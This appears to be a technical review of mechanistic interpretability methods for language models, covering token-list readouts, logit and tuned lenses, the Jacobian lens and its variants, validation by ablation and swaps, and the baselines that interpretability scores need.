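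An entropy neuron can have a large effect even though its list of scores is nearly flat. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a passage of 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. During the repeat, the model became very confident and one entropy neuron became more active. When they stopped that neuron from rising above its earlier average, the entropy of the predictions (how spread out the probabilities are) fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence. On other text, the neuron slightly worsened correct predictions but reduced the penalty when the model was confidently wrong.

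The paper also describes token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. One in Pythia-410M lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. The top tokens on its list would probably be rare strings that a reader would dismiss as noise, although the full set of scores is clearly ordered by frequency.

Both kinds of neuron are exceptions, and in the last layer a neuron's readout still usually agrees with the effect of removing it. A researcher can check for entropy neurons by measuring how much of a neuron's writing vector lies in directions that the unembedding maps to almost zero.

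### Writes that later components erase

The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons, so later components may remove information after other components have used it. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) traces a case of this in GELU-4L, a small four-layer research model. Direct logit attribution unembeds a component's actual output on a prompt to get its contribution to each logit.

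With the toy component from earlier sections, and normalisation ignored, erasure misleads this readout in four steps:

1. An early head writes (2, 1). The readout credits it with adding 4 to "dog".
2. Components in the next layers read this vector and use it for something else.
3. A later head reads the same vector and writes (−1.8, −0.9), which cancels 90% of it.
4. The stream reaches the unembedding with only (0.2, 0.1) left, which adds 0.4 to "dog".

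The readout of 4 correctly measures the early head's direct effect on "dog". But if a researcher removes the early head and lets the model recompute, the later head has nothing to cancel, and "dog" loses only 0.4. A readout of every component would show the cancellation, with +4 for the early head and −3.6 for the later one, but a readout of the early head alone would not.

In GELU-4L, the early head was in the first layer, and six of the eight heads in the third layer together removed about 91% of its output. To test whether these six heads were responding to that output, Janiak and colleagues hid it from them. About 91% of the output then remained after the third layer's attention, compared with 12% in a normal run. The early head's contributions to the logits, as measured by the readout, had a correlation of −0.70 with those of the erasing heads, which cancelled about 61% of the early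 head's measured contribution on average.

Janiak and colleagues also built four prompts on which the readout is misleading. One is "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which GELU-4L completes with "bottom". According to the readout, the early head favours "bottom" over "top". When they ran that head on 300 unrelated texts instead, its apparent contribution stayed the same, while those of other high-scoring heads changed sharply, so the head wasn't using the prompt to work out the answer. It could still have affected "bottom", since a head can raise a token's score by the same amount on every prompt. The evidence that little of this effect survives comes from the erasure measurements.

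Newer work suggests that partial erasure is common, not limited to one head in a four-layer model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's output typically had a cosine of −0.3 to −0.15 with the output of the layer before. If the two outputs have the same length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the later layer removes a fifth of the earlier layer's output. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the network. When Patrawala and colleagues varied the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed to match.

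No such pattern appeared in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models. This matters for token lists because much of the early work on them used GPT-2, where a component's write is less likely to be reversed immediately. The corrections also vary by direction. The next layer cancels the write completely in some directions and reinforces it in a smaller set, so a researcher can't fix a token list by scaling down all its scores.

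How much of a write to the residual stream survives to the unembedding depends strongly on the depth at which it is made. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a 12-layer model of the same design as GPT-2 small and added vectors to its residual stream at different depths. Vectors added before the second layer kept about a tenth of their direction, while those added in the last third of the network kept up to eight tenths.

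### Do the top-ranked neurons matter?

A readout that gets the size of each effect wrong may still be useful if it identifies the components whose removal matters. In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou (2023) tested this with questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. For each of several scores, they selected the ten MLP neurons that scored highest for the correct answer, set them to zero and measured the answer's probability again.

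| How they chose the ten neurons | GPT-2 large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Size of the activation | 8.6% | 22.9% |
| Answer's rank in the neuron's token list | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| Activation combined with that rank | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| Answer's log-probability from the neuron's output alone | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Increase in the answer's log-probability when the output joins the stream | 3.4% | 9.2% |

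The token list alone was a weak guide to which neurons mattered. In Llama-7B, removing the neurons whose lists ranked the answer highest caused a drop of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 12.3 for those chosen by the best score. Choosing neurons by both list and activation increased the drop to 8.5 points. Activation alone was useless, since the most active neurons may be promoting some other word. A list describes what a neuron would promote if it fired, so it helps to find the important neurons only when combined with how strongly they fire on the given text.

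Removing a larger group of 200 attention neurons (single channels of a head's output) and 100 MLP neurons, chosen separately for each question, cut the answer's probability by more than 99% in both models. Removing 300 random neurons cut it by 0.14%.

Yu and Ananiadou also searched the shallower MLP layers for neurons whose output activates the highest-scoring attention neurons. Removing 1,000 of these MLP neurons for each question lowered the answer's probability by about 95%, while removing 1,000 random neurons lowered it by 1.1%. Few of the shallow neurons had readable token lists, so searching the model by reading lists would have found many of the neurons that write the answer but missed almost all of those that activate them.

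Oskin's more recent results show that signed readouts can pick out surprisingly small groups of components, because many contributions to a logit cancel. Suppose some components add 80 to a token's logit in total and others subtract 70, leaving a net of 10. Explaining 90% of the net requires only enough of the largest positive contributions to add up to 9. Ignoring the signs means covering 90% of 150, or 135, which requires far more of the model. Across 18 models, the opposing contributions totaled a median of seven times the net.

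In the 12-layer model, 53 neurons and attention channels accounted for 90% of the net contribution to a prediction. Removing 13 components changed the model's answer, while removing 13 random ones didn't. The model still produced the same token with just eight components active at the final position and every other neuron and attention channel there set to zero. It never did so with eight random components on any of 115 predictions. In 12 models from other developers, with up to 7 billion parameters, the number of components needed ranged from two to 16.

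These results are strong for readouts that use the activations on a particular prompt, but they don't carry over to bare token lists. Oskin found that reading a component's writing vector on its own narrows down which tokens the component drives only to about a seventh of the vocabulary.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), which compares everyday reasoning in people and language models, checked direct logit attribution against the removal of individual heads and found strong agreement on its own prompts. This result is compatible with the scatter in Pythia-410M. On a narrow set of similar prompts, a head's role and the model's compensation for its removal probably vary less from one text to the next.

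### Does the lens rely on what the model relies on?

The tests so far concern what components write to the residual stream. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) asked a similar question about reading the stream itself. They had reason to doubt the plain logit lens because, in the open models BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token in more than half the layers was often just the input word. Their tuned lens adjusts the stream before the unembedding, using a matrix and an offset trained for each layer to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final prediction.

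A learned lens might get good predictions from information that the model does not use. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the stream that most affected the lens's output. They measured a direction's influence by setting the stream's component along it to its average and computing the average KL divergence between the lens's outputs before and after the change. They then made the same change inside the running model and measured how much its final output moved.

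At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model. However, even directions that hardly affected the lens had some effect on the model.

Two interventions can be equally strong and still favour different tokens, so Belrose and colleagues also compared the direction of the changes. They replaced the stream's values along a lens's ten most influential directions with values from another text. They measured how similarly the lens's and the model's probabilities shifted, giving more weight to likely tokens. In Pythia-160M, agreement rose with depth and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. Token lists use the same uncorrected unembedding as the logit lens, so this is indirect evidence that they would benefit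 from a correction too.

The tuned lens no longer has the best results on these two causal tests. Li and Janson have since built a lens that translates between layers using the model's own MLP layers, with far fewer learned parameters. It did significantly better than the tuned lens on both tests at every layer.

### Following the gradient instead

Unlike a projection, a gradient can take account of what later layers do with a component's write. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, scored MLP neurons by

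attribution = (change in the neuron's activation between two prompts) · (gradient of the output with respect to that activation).

The output was the difference between two logits, such as "are" minus "is" after "The parents". To keep the gradient stable, the researchers calculated it on a simplified copy of the model, in which they froze the attention patterns, the normalisation divisors and part of each neuron's activation function. They then tested the selected neurons in the original model by setting all the other neurons to their average activations:

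faithfulness = (result with only the selected neurons − result with none) / (result of the intact model − result with none).

If the intact model prefers "are" by 4 logits, the fully ablated model has no preference, and the selected neurons alone give a preference of 3.8 logits, their faithfulness is 0.95. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness on subject–verb agreement. Results from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B further supported the finding that small groups of neurons are enough.

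Arora and colleagues also examined single neurons on 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" One neuron in layer 23 had an automatically generated description about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. They could make the model name the state instead of its capital in most of the questions by scaling this neuron's activation. But steering didn't confirm every label. In the Dallas example, steering a group of neurons they had labelled "state" didn't change the model's top answer at any strength they tried.

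This study shows that choosing neurons by their estimated influence on the output works well in a current type of model, even on a task where much of that influence passes through later layers. It doesn't test token lists, and high faithfulness for a group of neurons doesn't mean that each neuron's score is accurate.

The table brings the comparisons together. The last column mixes correlations, probabilities and counts, so the rows can't be averaged into one rate.

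| Study | Component | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | whole layers, Chinchilla 7B | unembedding score against ablation score | poor except in late layers |
| Rushing and Nanda | single heads, Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama | direct effect against change in the correct logit | partial on average, with no clear relation for many heads |
| Stolfo and colleagues | last-layer neurons, GPT-2 small | effect on loss with divisor frozen and free | close for 100 random neurons, poor for six entropy neurons |
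| Janiak and colleagues | one early head, GELU-4L | readout against later erasure | about 61% of the readout cancelled |
| Yu and Ananiadou | ten MLP neurons per question, Llama-7B | answer's probability after removal, from 21.5% | 18.1% using the token list alone, 9.2% using the best score |
| Belrose and colleagues | directions in the stream, Pythia-410M | influence on the tuned lens against influence on the model | rank correlation of 0.89 at layer 18 |
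| Ahmad and colleagues | directions with truth-related token lists, four models | effect on true/false verdicts | one or two neurons per model carry over half |
| Oskin | neurons and attention channels, 12-layer model | removal of 13 components | answer changes, unlike with 13 random ones |
| *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* | single heads | direct logit attribution against removal | strong on its own prompts |
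| Arora and colleagues | MLP neurons, Llama-3.1-8B | faithfulness of neurons chosen by gradient | nearly perfect with about 200 neurons |

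## Do readouts computed from causal effects work better?

A projected token list often misdescribes an early component because it leaves out the effect of later layers. Ablation includes that effect, but only for the texts and tokens that a researcher tests. In July 2026, Anthropic proposed the Jacobian lens, a readout meant to include the later layers' response in the token list itself. It estimates how a small change at one layer alters the final residual stream, averages that estimate over many texts, and converts the result into token scores. In large models, it finds concepts that the plain unembedding misses, but a word on its list may still play no part in the model's computation.

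### From slopes to a token list

A Jacobian is a table of slopes. For a function that turns one vector into another, the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes when input j changes slightly. Here the input is the residual stream h_l at layer l and position t. The output is the final residual stream at position t′, which is either the same position or a later one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, averages these tables:

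J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t.

The average covers 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens and gives one square matrix per layer. The readout is then

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l · h_l)).

If J_l is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this formula is the logit lens. Replacing h_l with a component's output vector gives a corrected token list for that component.

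The early component from the opening section shows what the correction does. It writes (−1, 1.5), and a later neuron responds by writing (4, 2). If the neuron's response is proportional to the early write, the Jacobian turns (−1, 1.5) into (3, 3.5), the sum of the two writes, in texts where the neuron is active. The Jacobian is the identity in texts where the neuron is inactive. The table gives the token scores before normalisation.

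| Token | Logit lens | Jacobian lens, neuron active in all texts | Jacobian lens, neuron active in half of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | −2 | 6 | 2 |
| puppy | −0.75 | 6.25 | 2.75 |
| cat | 0.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| the | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| tax | 1 | −3 | −1 |

If the neuron is always active, the corrected list has the three pets at the top, where the logit lens had "the" and "tax". If the neuron is active in only half of the texts, the top three are "cat", "puppy" and "the", although the component doesn't have that effect in any single text.

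### What the average leaves out

The slopes differ from text to text because the model is nonlinear, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues average them because they want to know what a vector generally disposes the model to say, and a Jacobian from one prompt mixes that with how the model uses the vector in that prompt. Averaging also cancels opposite effects, so a component that raises "dog" by 4 in half of all texts and lowers it by 4 in the rest scores zero. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) predicts the lens's behaviour from the size of an effect and two measures of its consistency, one across contexts and one across the distance between positions.

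Slopes also describe only small changes. Suppose a later neuron fires when its input exceeds 1, and the input is now 0.5. A slight increase has no effect, so the slope is zero. A component that adds a full unit would switch the neuron on, but the Jacobian for that text misses this effect. Real components often write large vectors, so the lens can be wrong about the effect of removing one. The lens should still capture part of the self-repair described in the previous section, because later layers can respond to the small change.

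Some of the averaging may add more noise than information. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the large Jacobians are concentrated in relatively few pairs of positions. Many are on the diagonal, where a position affects itself, and others involve a few particular positions. The paper proposes building the lens from only the pairs with the largest Jacobians.

*REVEAL* (2026) notes that averaging the Jacobians of the residual stream is not the same as averaging the changes in the logits, because the final normalisation has a different slope in each context. The resulting scores therefore rank tokens, but a score of 6 doesn't predict that a logit will rise by 6. The slope test recommended earlier, which compares predicted and measured changes, needs a separate calculation. The Jacobian also stops just before the final normalisation, so the lens misses neurons that work by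 changing the normalisation's divisor, such as the entropy neurons.

### Swapping one word for another

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested the lens mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked the model to think of an item from one of fourteen categories, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. Just before the answer, they compared the lens scores of ten candidate answers with the model's next-token logits. The two rankings were typically highly correlated, and more so in later layers. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the lens is computed from effects on the output and becomes the ordinary readout near the end of the network.

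A readout is less likely to pass an intervention test merely because of how it was constructed. A token's lens vector at layer l is its row of W_U · J_l. The researchers measured how much of each of two tokens' lens vectors the residual stream contained, then swapped the two amounts. If the stream contained 5 units of "soccer" and 1 of "rugby", it would contain 1 and 5 after the swap, with everything outside those two directions unchanged. They chose only replacements that were not among the model's ten most likely answers before the swap. After it, the replacement reached the top five in 88% of trials.

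Any direction that represents rugby might have worked just as well. To check, the researchers built concept vectors without the lens by recording the stream after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a lens component, made of up to 16 lens vectors with positive weights, and a remainder.

| What they swapped | Replacement reaches the top five |
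|---|---|
| The two tokens' lens vectors | 88% |
| The lens components of the concept vectors | 59% |
| The remainders | 5% |

The lens component accounted for only 6–7% of a concept vector's variance, so most of the vector had little to do with naming the concept. The remainder's 5% also depended on the lens directions, since it fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values throughout the run.

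The researchers rescaled every change to the same size, so these figures compare directions at equal strength. A component with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length, so rescaling it to full length makes it roughly four times as strong as it was in the concept vector, while the remainder hardly changes. The experiment is good evidence that the lens picks out the directions most effective at changing the answer, but it doesn't measure how much of the effect those directions produce at their original size.

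Asking a model to name something also favours a lens built from effects on the model's output. A stricter test uses words the model never outputs. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to infer that the animal is a spider. The lens lists "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap gave the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

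The animal swap took effect about 17 percent earlier than the number swap. This suggests that the vector for "ant" doesn't simply contain some of the vector for "6", since both swaps should take effect at the same depth if it did. The researchers also repeated the split into a lens component and a remainder on 90 prompts. Swapping the lens component changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, or 6% when the lens coordinates were held fixed.

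The lens also showed the steps of an arithmetic problem in the right order. When Opus 4.5 processed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 and the answer 49 reached the top of the lens's token list at successively later layers. Activation patching, which doesn't rely on the lens, showed that each number mattered at about the depth where it had appeared in the lens.

### Words that are listed but not used

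Whether a swap works depends heavily on the concept. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues exchanged one item for another in prompts about countries, months, animals and numbers, such as "the capital of France is". The expected new answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength. Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 trials and swaps between numbers in none at normal strength. Swaps failed more often when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens directions. The model may handle small numbers in another way, or it may represent them in directions that the lens vectors for number words don't match.

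A word can also be high on the list in two tasks but affect the model's output in only one. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages without naming their language. "Spanish" was on the lens's list about as often when the model continued a Spanish passage as when it named the language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model answer "French" when asked for the language and "Victor Hugo" when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. After the same swap, the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

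The effect of a listed word's vector can even change with depth. For 63 descriptions that implied a concept, such as croissants and the Louvre for France, the researchers removed that concept's lens vector. In late layers, this made the model less likely to say the word. In earlier layers, it hardly affected the model's ability to name the concept, but when the model was supposed to name something else, it named the original concept about five times as often. Labelling the early vector "promotes France" would therefore have missed its role in avoiding the word.

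*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) provides a clear counterexample to the claim that lens directions carry most of the causal effect. The model had an acceptance rate of 46.7%. Swapping the lens component of its internal state left the rate between 45.0% and 46.7%, whether the component had 5 lens vectors or 200. Swapping the rest of the state reduced the rate to zero, as did swapping the whole state. A random change of the same size outside the lens component reduced it only to 35.0%, so general disruption explains only part of the drop. The lens list at that position contained readable words such as "but", "incorrectly" and "instead", but the directions that controlled acceptance were outside the lens component.

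Anthropic's own measurements also show that most of the model's internal state lies outside the lens component. In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, about 25 lens vectors were typically active at once, where a vector counted as active if adding it improved the reconstruction more than adding a random direction did. Together they explained at most 10% of the stream's variance beyond what random directions explained.

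### Against the other lenses

To compare their method systematically with the logit lens and the tuned lens, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues built six sets of prompts. In each prompt, the model had to compute a known intermediate word that was in neither the input nor the output. In one set, for example, the model had to write a second line that rhymed with the first, and the intermediate word was the planned rhyme. Other sets used misspelled words, arithmetic or questions in other languages.

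They scored each lens by pass@k, the share of intermediates that appear among its top k tokens at any layer. Suppose the intermediate's best ranks across layers on four prompts are 3, 8, 40 and 2,000. Then pass@10 is 50% and pass@100 is 75%. To avoid depending on one value of k, they measured the area under the curve of pass@k against the logarithm of k, scaled so that a perfect lens scores 1.

| Test | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
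|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the intermediate word | best on all six sets | second | last |
| Effect of removing the word's direction, two-step questions | about twice that of the others | about half | about half |
| Changing the answer by a swap | highest success | lower | lower |
| Predicting the model's next token | worst through most of the network | between the two | best at every depth |

The Jacobian lens outperformed the logit lens substantially on four of the six sets, but only modestly on two-step factual questions and on passages that evoke an unnamed concept. The researchers still call the logit lens very useful in practice, and it needs no fitting.

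The pass@k score is fairly generous because the word only has to appear at one layer. With 25 layers and k = 10, a lens can list up to 250 different tokens. A lens whose list changes a lot between layers covers more tokens than one that repeats the same ten. This could favour the Jacobian lens over the tuned lens, which tends to repeat the model's eventual answer from early layers on. The scoring rule can't explain why removing the Jacobian lens's directions had a larger effect.

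The last row of the table shows why the tuned lens did poorly. It is trained to match the model's final prediction, so it outputs the answer before the model has finished the steps leading to it. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, its advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from a fixed offset that doesn't depend on the text. A readout can therefore score well at predicting the next token even if it contains almost no information about the current activation.

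The results of the comparison changed little when the researchers froze the attention patterns, restricted the effects to the present position or to future positions, or replaced averages with medians. Freezing the attention patterns could, however, make the directions' causal effects larger. On Sonnet 4.5, the lens beat both alternatives even when fitted on only ten prompts.

Results on open models broadly support the comparison. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports a replication of the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. *J-Space* (2026) reports a test of a version of the spider prompt on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The Jacobian lens listed "spiders" from layer 21 and ranked it first at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens listed "spider" only after layer 26. *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, reports that the lens also makes middle layers readable in Qwen3.5-0.8B,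 a much smaller model.

### A failure on GPT-2

An independent test on GPT-2 gave the opposite result. A self-described beginner fitted the Jacobian lens to the small and medium models and compared it with the logit lens on 60 prompts, by how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. The Jacobian lens did better at none of the 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at one of 23 in GPT-2 medium, where the difference was a single rank. In the early layers of the small model, the Jacobian lens's median rank for that token was in the thousands.

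A coding error or a lack of data is an unlikely explanation. Setting J_l to the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the computed slopes matched measured changes in the network to about one part in a million. The first fit used only 30 sequences, compared with Anthropic's 1,000, but a second fit with 150 gave much the same result.

The choice of test matters more. Anthropic found that the Jacobian lens was also the worst of the three at predicting Sonnet 4.5's next token, so the GPT-2 result mostly reproduces a known weakness. That experiment left out the tests the lens passed on larger models, which were finding unspoken intermediate steps and swapping directions.

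A second measure, how well each lens predicted the next five tokens of the text, is harder to dismiss because it seems closer to the purpose of a lens that averages over later positions. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens was worse by 8 to 9 nats at every distance, which corresponds to giving the right tokens a probability several thousand times lower. In GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from 5.0 nats for the first token to 7.3 for the fifth. But the concepts a model uses to predict the next words need not be those words themselves.

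GPT-2 is also an unusually favourable case for the logit lens. Patrawala and colleagues found that its layers lack the immediate corrections common in newer models, so the logit lens loses less by ignoring later layers. GPT-2's small size may contribute, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, given the tutorial's result on a Qwen model of similar size. The failure is only a weak reason to distrust the lens on Sonnet 4.5, but it does justify testing the lens on each model before relying on it.

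In the GPT-2 experiment, setting all but the largest 1% of the entries in J_l to zero made the Jacobian lens win at 7 of 11 layers. But across the 60 prompts, only nine different tokens came first, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. The lens had scored well by listing common tokens whatever the text was about. A lens that does this can score well on any measure based on the rank of the next token, because the next token is often a common one.

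Both lenses share a fixed offset in GPT-2's final step that favours common tokens. Its correlation with the logarithm of token frequency was 0.66. Without this offset, the median rank at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens, which is worse than chance in a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The Jacobian lens still did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers, so the offset had improved the results of both lenses without changing which one did better.

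*Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of how models yield to a majority, measures how often a name that matters to the question appears in the lens's top 100 tokens and subtracts how often a comparable control name does. If the relevant name appears in 30% of cases and the control in 12%, the score is 0.18. The subtraction corrects for lenses that list common names regardless of the text, which would score about zero.

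### Changing the backward pass

The Jacobian lens's noisy readouts in early layers have two possible explanations. Those layers may not yet contain concepts in a form the model could put into words, or errors may build up as the calculation works backwards from the end of the network. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, by Blank and colleagues, argues for the second explanation. It keeps the averaging and the readout but changes how the slopes pass through each layer, using three rules:

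- It treats the divisor of each normalisation as a constant.
- It treats the curved part of a neuron's activation function as a constant multiplier.
- It halves the slopes where a gated neuron multiplies two numbers.

The third rule is the easiest to check by hand. If the two numbers are 2 and 3, the neuron's product is 6. The slope is 3 for the first number and 2 for the second, so multiplying each number by its slope and adding the results gives 2 · 3 + 3 · 2 = 12, twice the product. Halving both slopes brings the total to 6.

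The second rule can reverse the direction of an effect. A common activation function, SiLU, multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1. At an input of −2, the output is −0.24 and the true slope is −0.09, so raising the input slightly lowers the output. The R-lens instead uses the factor itself, 0.12, as the slope. It therefore does not measure the average effect of a small change, and has to be justified by its test results.

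Blank and colleagues scored the lenses on five kinds of prompt similar to Anthropic's, by whether the intermediate word was among the top ten tokens. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest dense model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model. It did better on every other model they tested, and its lead was largest on the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Word in the text | Concept | R-lens | Jacobian lens |
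|---|---|---|---|
| sushi | Japan | layer 2 | layer 14 |
| Jordan | basketball | layer 4 | layer 20 |
| aganst (a misspelling) | against | layer 4 | never |

The size of the improvement depends on the scoring rule. Blank and colleagues average pass@10 over layers, so a lens that finds "Japan" from layer 2 onward gets credit at twelve more layers than one that finds it from layer 14 onward. Anthropic's version counts a word once if it appears at any layer, so both lenses would get full credit for "Japan". Blank and colleagues say the R-lens is mainly useful for following a computation through the layers, since the Jacobian lens also finds most of the same concepts at later layers.

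An early readout might also reflect only an association with the word that the model never uses. To test this, the researchers removed the intermediate's direction on 30 two-step questions and sampled eight answers to each. On nearly all models, removing the R-lens direction lowered accuracy much more than removing the Jacobian or logit lens direction. When they removed directions only in the first half of the layers, two of the smaller mixture-of-experts models were exceptions. The sample is small, but the result supports the view that some of the noise in early layers comes from the Jacobian lens rather than the model.

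Blank and colleagues have released matched pairs of the two lenses for eight models, as *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*. Matching prevents differences in the training text from being mistaken for differences between methods. Researchers can also bias a comparison by picking the best-looking layer after seeing the results. *U-Space* (2026) avoids this by fixing the readout at two-thirds of the depth for every model and experiment.

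### Concepts without a token of their own

All of these lenses give one score per token, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists first among the Jacobian lens's weaknesses. In a transcript about blackmail, the lens shows "black" and "ext", which a reader has to recognise as the beginnings of "blackmail" and "extortion". The lens also performs much worse on two-step questions as the intermediate word gets longer.

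Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tried a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, a model writes passages that lead up to the word without using it. The word's vector is the average stream at the end of those passages, adjusted to emphasise how they differ from passages for other words. On 126 questions whose intermediate words had one to four tokens, the lens found words with more tokens about as often as words with fewer. Swapping "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" changed the stated nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, but swapping the names' first tokens did not.

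The template lens isn't a pure readout of causal effects, though, because it learns which activations come before a word. As a result, it sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does. Some words appeared near the top of its lists for many unrelated texts, and the researchers removed them from the vocabulary. A coherence score would not detect that problem, since a list can be coherent and still be nearly the same for every text.

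### Features and neurons

Most of this evidence concerns the whole residual stream, whereas a token list usually describes one component. The correction is easy to apply to a component's vector, but the result may be uninformative. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that only a small fraction of SAE features write in directions that a few lens vectors can approximate well. The others were mostly features for syntax and bookkeeping. The lens still ranks the whole vocabulary for such a feature, and the top tokens may seem to share a theme even though they describe little of the vector.

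Neurons may be better suited to the method. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to read the output vectors of single neurons. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This seems to conflict with Avrahamy and colleagues' view that neurons normally mix concepts, but the two groups may be counting different things. A vector can contain several themes even if only one matters in a given text.

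Such a count can also depend on whether one reads a neuron's inputs or its output. For example, the inputs to the Llama neuron that adds "John" concern two unrelated topics, but its output is that single name.

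## Which baselines does a score need before it means anything?

A coherence of 0.3 or a label accuracy of 80% means little without a null baseline, which is the score the same method gives when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper gets a similar result from BERT, an early language model, with random weights. A simple classifier using the random model's activations did better than chance at telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

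To compare a component with a baseline, a researcher scores B random substitutes in the same way and calculates

p = (1 + substitutes that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

A baseline estimates how often a meaningless substitute would score as high as the component. Twenty substitutes are enough for a rough test, because if none of them scores as high, p is 1/21, or 0.048. The choice of substitute determines which explanation for a high score the test can exclude.

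| Baseline | What stays the same | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | the unembedding | the vocabulary's own clusters produced the theme |
| Shuffled lists | the pool of listed tokens | certain kinds of token score well in any combination |
| Swapped labels | the labels and the judge | the label is vague enough to fit any component |
| Random components at equal strength | the size of the disturbance | any disturbance that large would move these tokens |
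| Randomly initialised models | the architecture, text and scoring method | the score comes from the text or architecture, not from training |

### Random vectors and shuffled lists

Scores for random vectors show how much coherence comes from the vocabulary alone, since tokens with similar unembedding rows tend to appear in the same lists whatever the vector. Researchers usually give the random vectors the same length as the component's vector. Length doesn't affect the list, because the final normalisation removes it, but it matters when researchers add the vector to the residual stream.

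A random-vector baseline depends on how the vectors are drawn. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes drawing them either evenly from all directions or with the same covariance as the model's real activations. The covariance-matched baseline is usually stricter, because a component that outscores only the evenly drawn vectors may just point where most activations point.

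The baseline also has to be scored on the same kind of text as the component. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, label scores were much lower on random text alone than on a mixture that included the most activating passages, so comparing a score from one with a baseline from the other would have been misleading. The learned features still beat the baselines when both were scored on random text.

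A researcher makes shuffled lists by pooling the tokens from many components' lists and dealing them out again at random. The new lists have the same mixture of common words, capitals and fragments, but the tokens in each list no longer come from a single component. If a language model rates real lists 2.5 out of 3 and shuffled ones 2.3, it is mostly responding to the kind of token. Shuffled lists are too easy to beat on their own, because shuffling separates tokens like "thank" and "Thank", which even a random vector would probably list together. A component should therefore score higher than both shuffled lists and lists from random vectors.

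### Swapped labels

A judge that accepts most labels will make any labeller look good. To measure this, a researcher gives each component another component's label and repeats the test. If accuracy is 85% with the original labels and 80% with swapped ones, only 5 points depend on matching each label to its component. Swaps between components with similar token lists are the hardest test, and they show whether "drinks" fits its neuron better than "food" does.

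The choice of accuracy measure also matters. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* gives the example of a neuron that fires on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of pictures activating the neuron that a label covers, and precision is the share of covered pictures that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that are covered and activate the neuron, divided by the number that meet at least one of those conditions.

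| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

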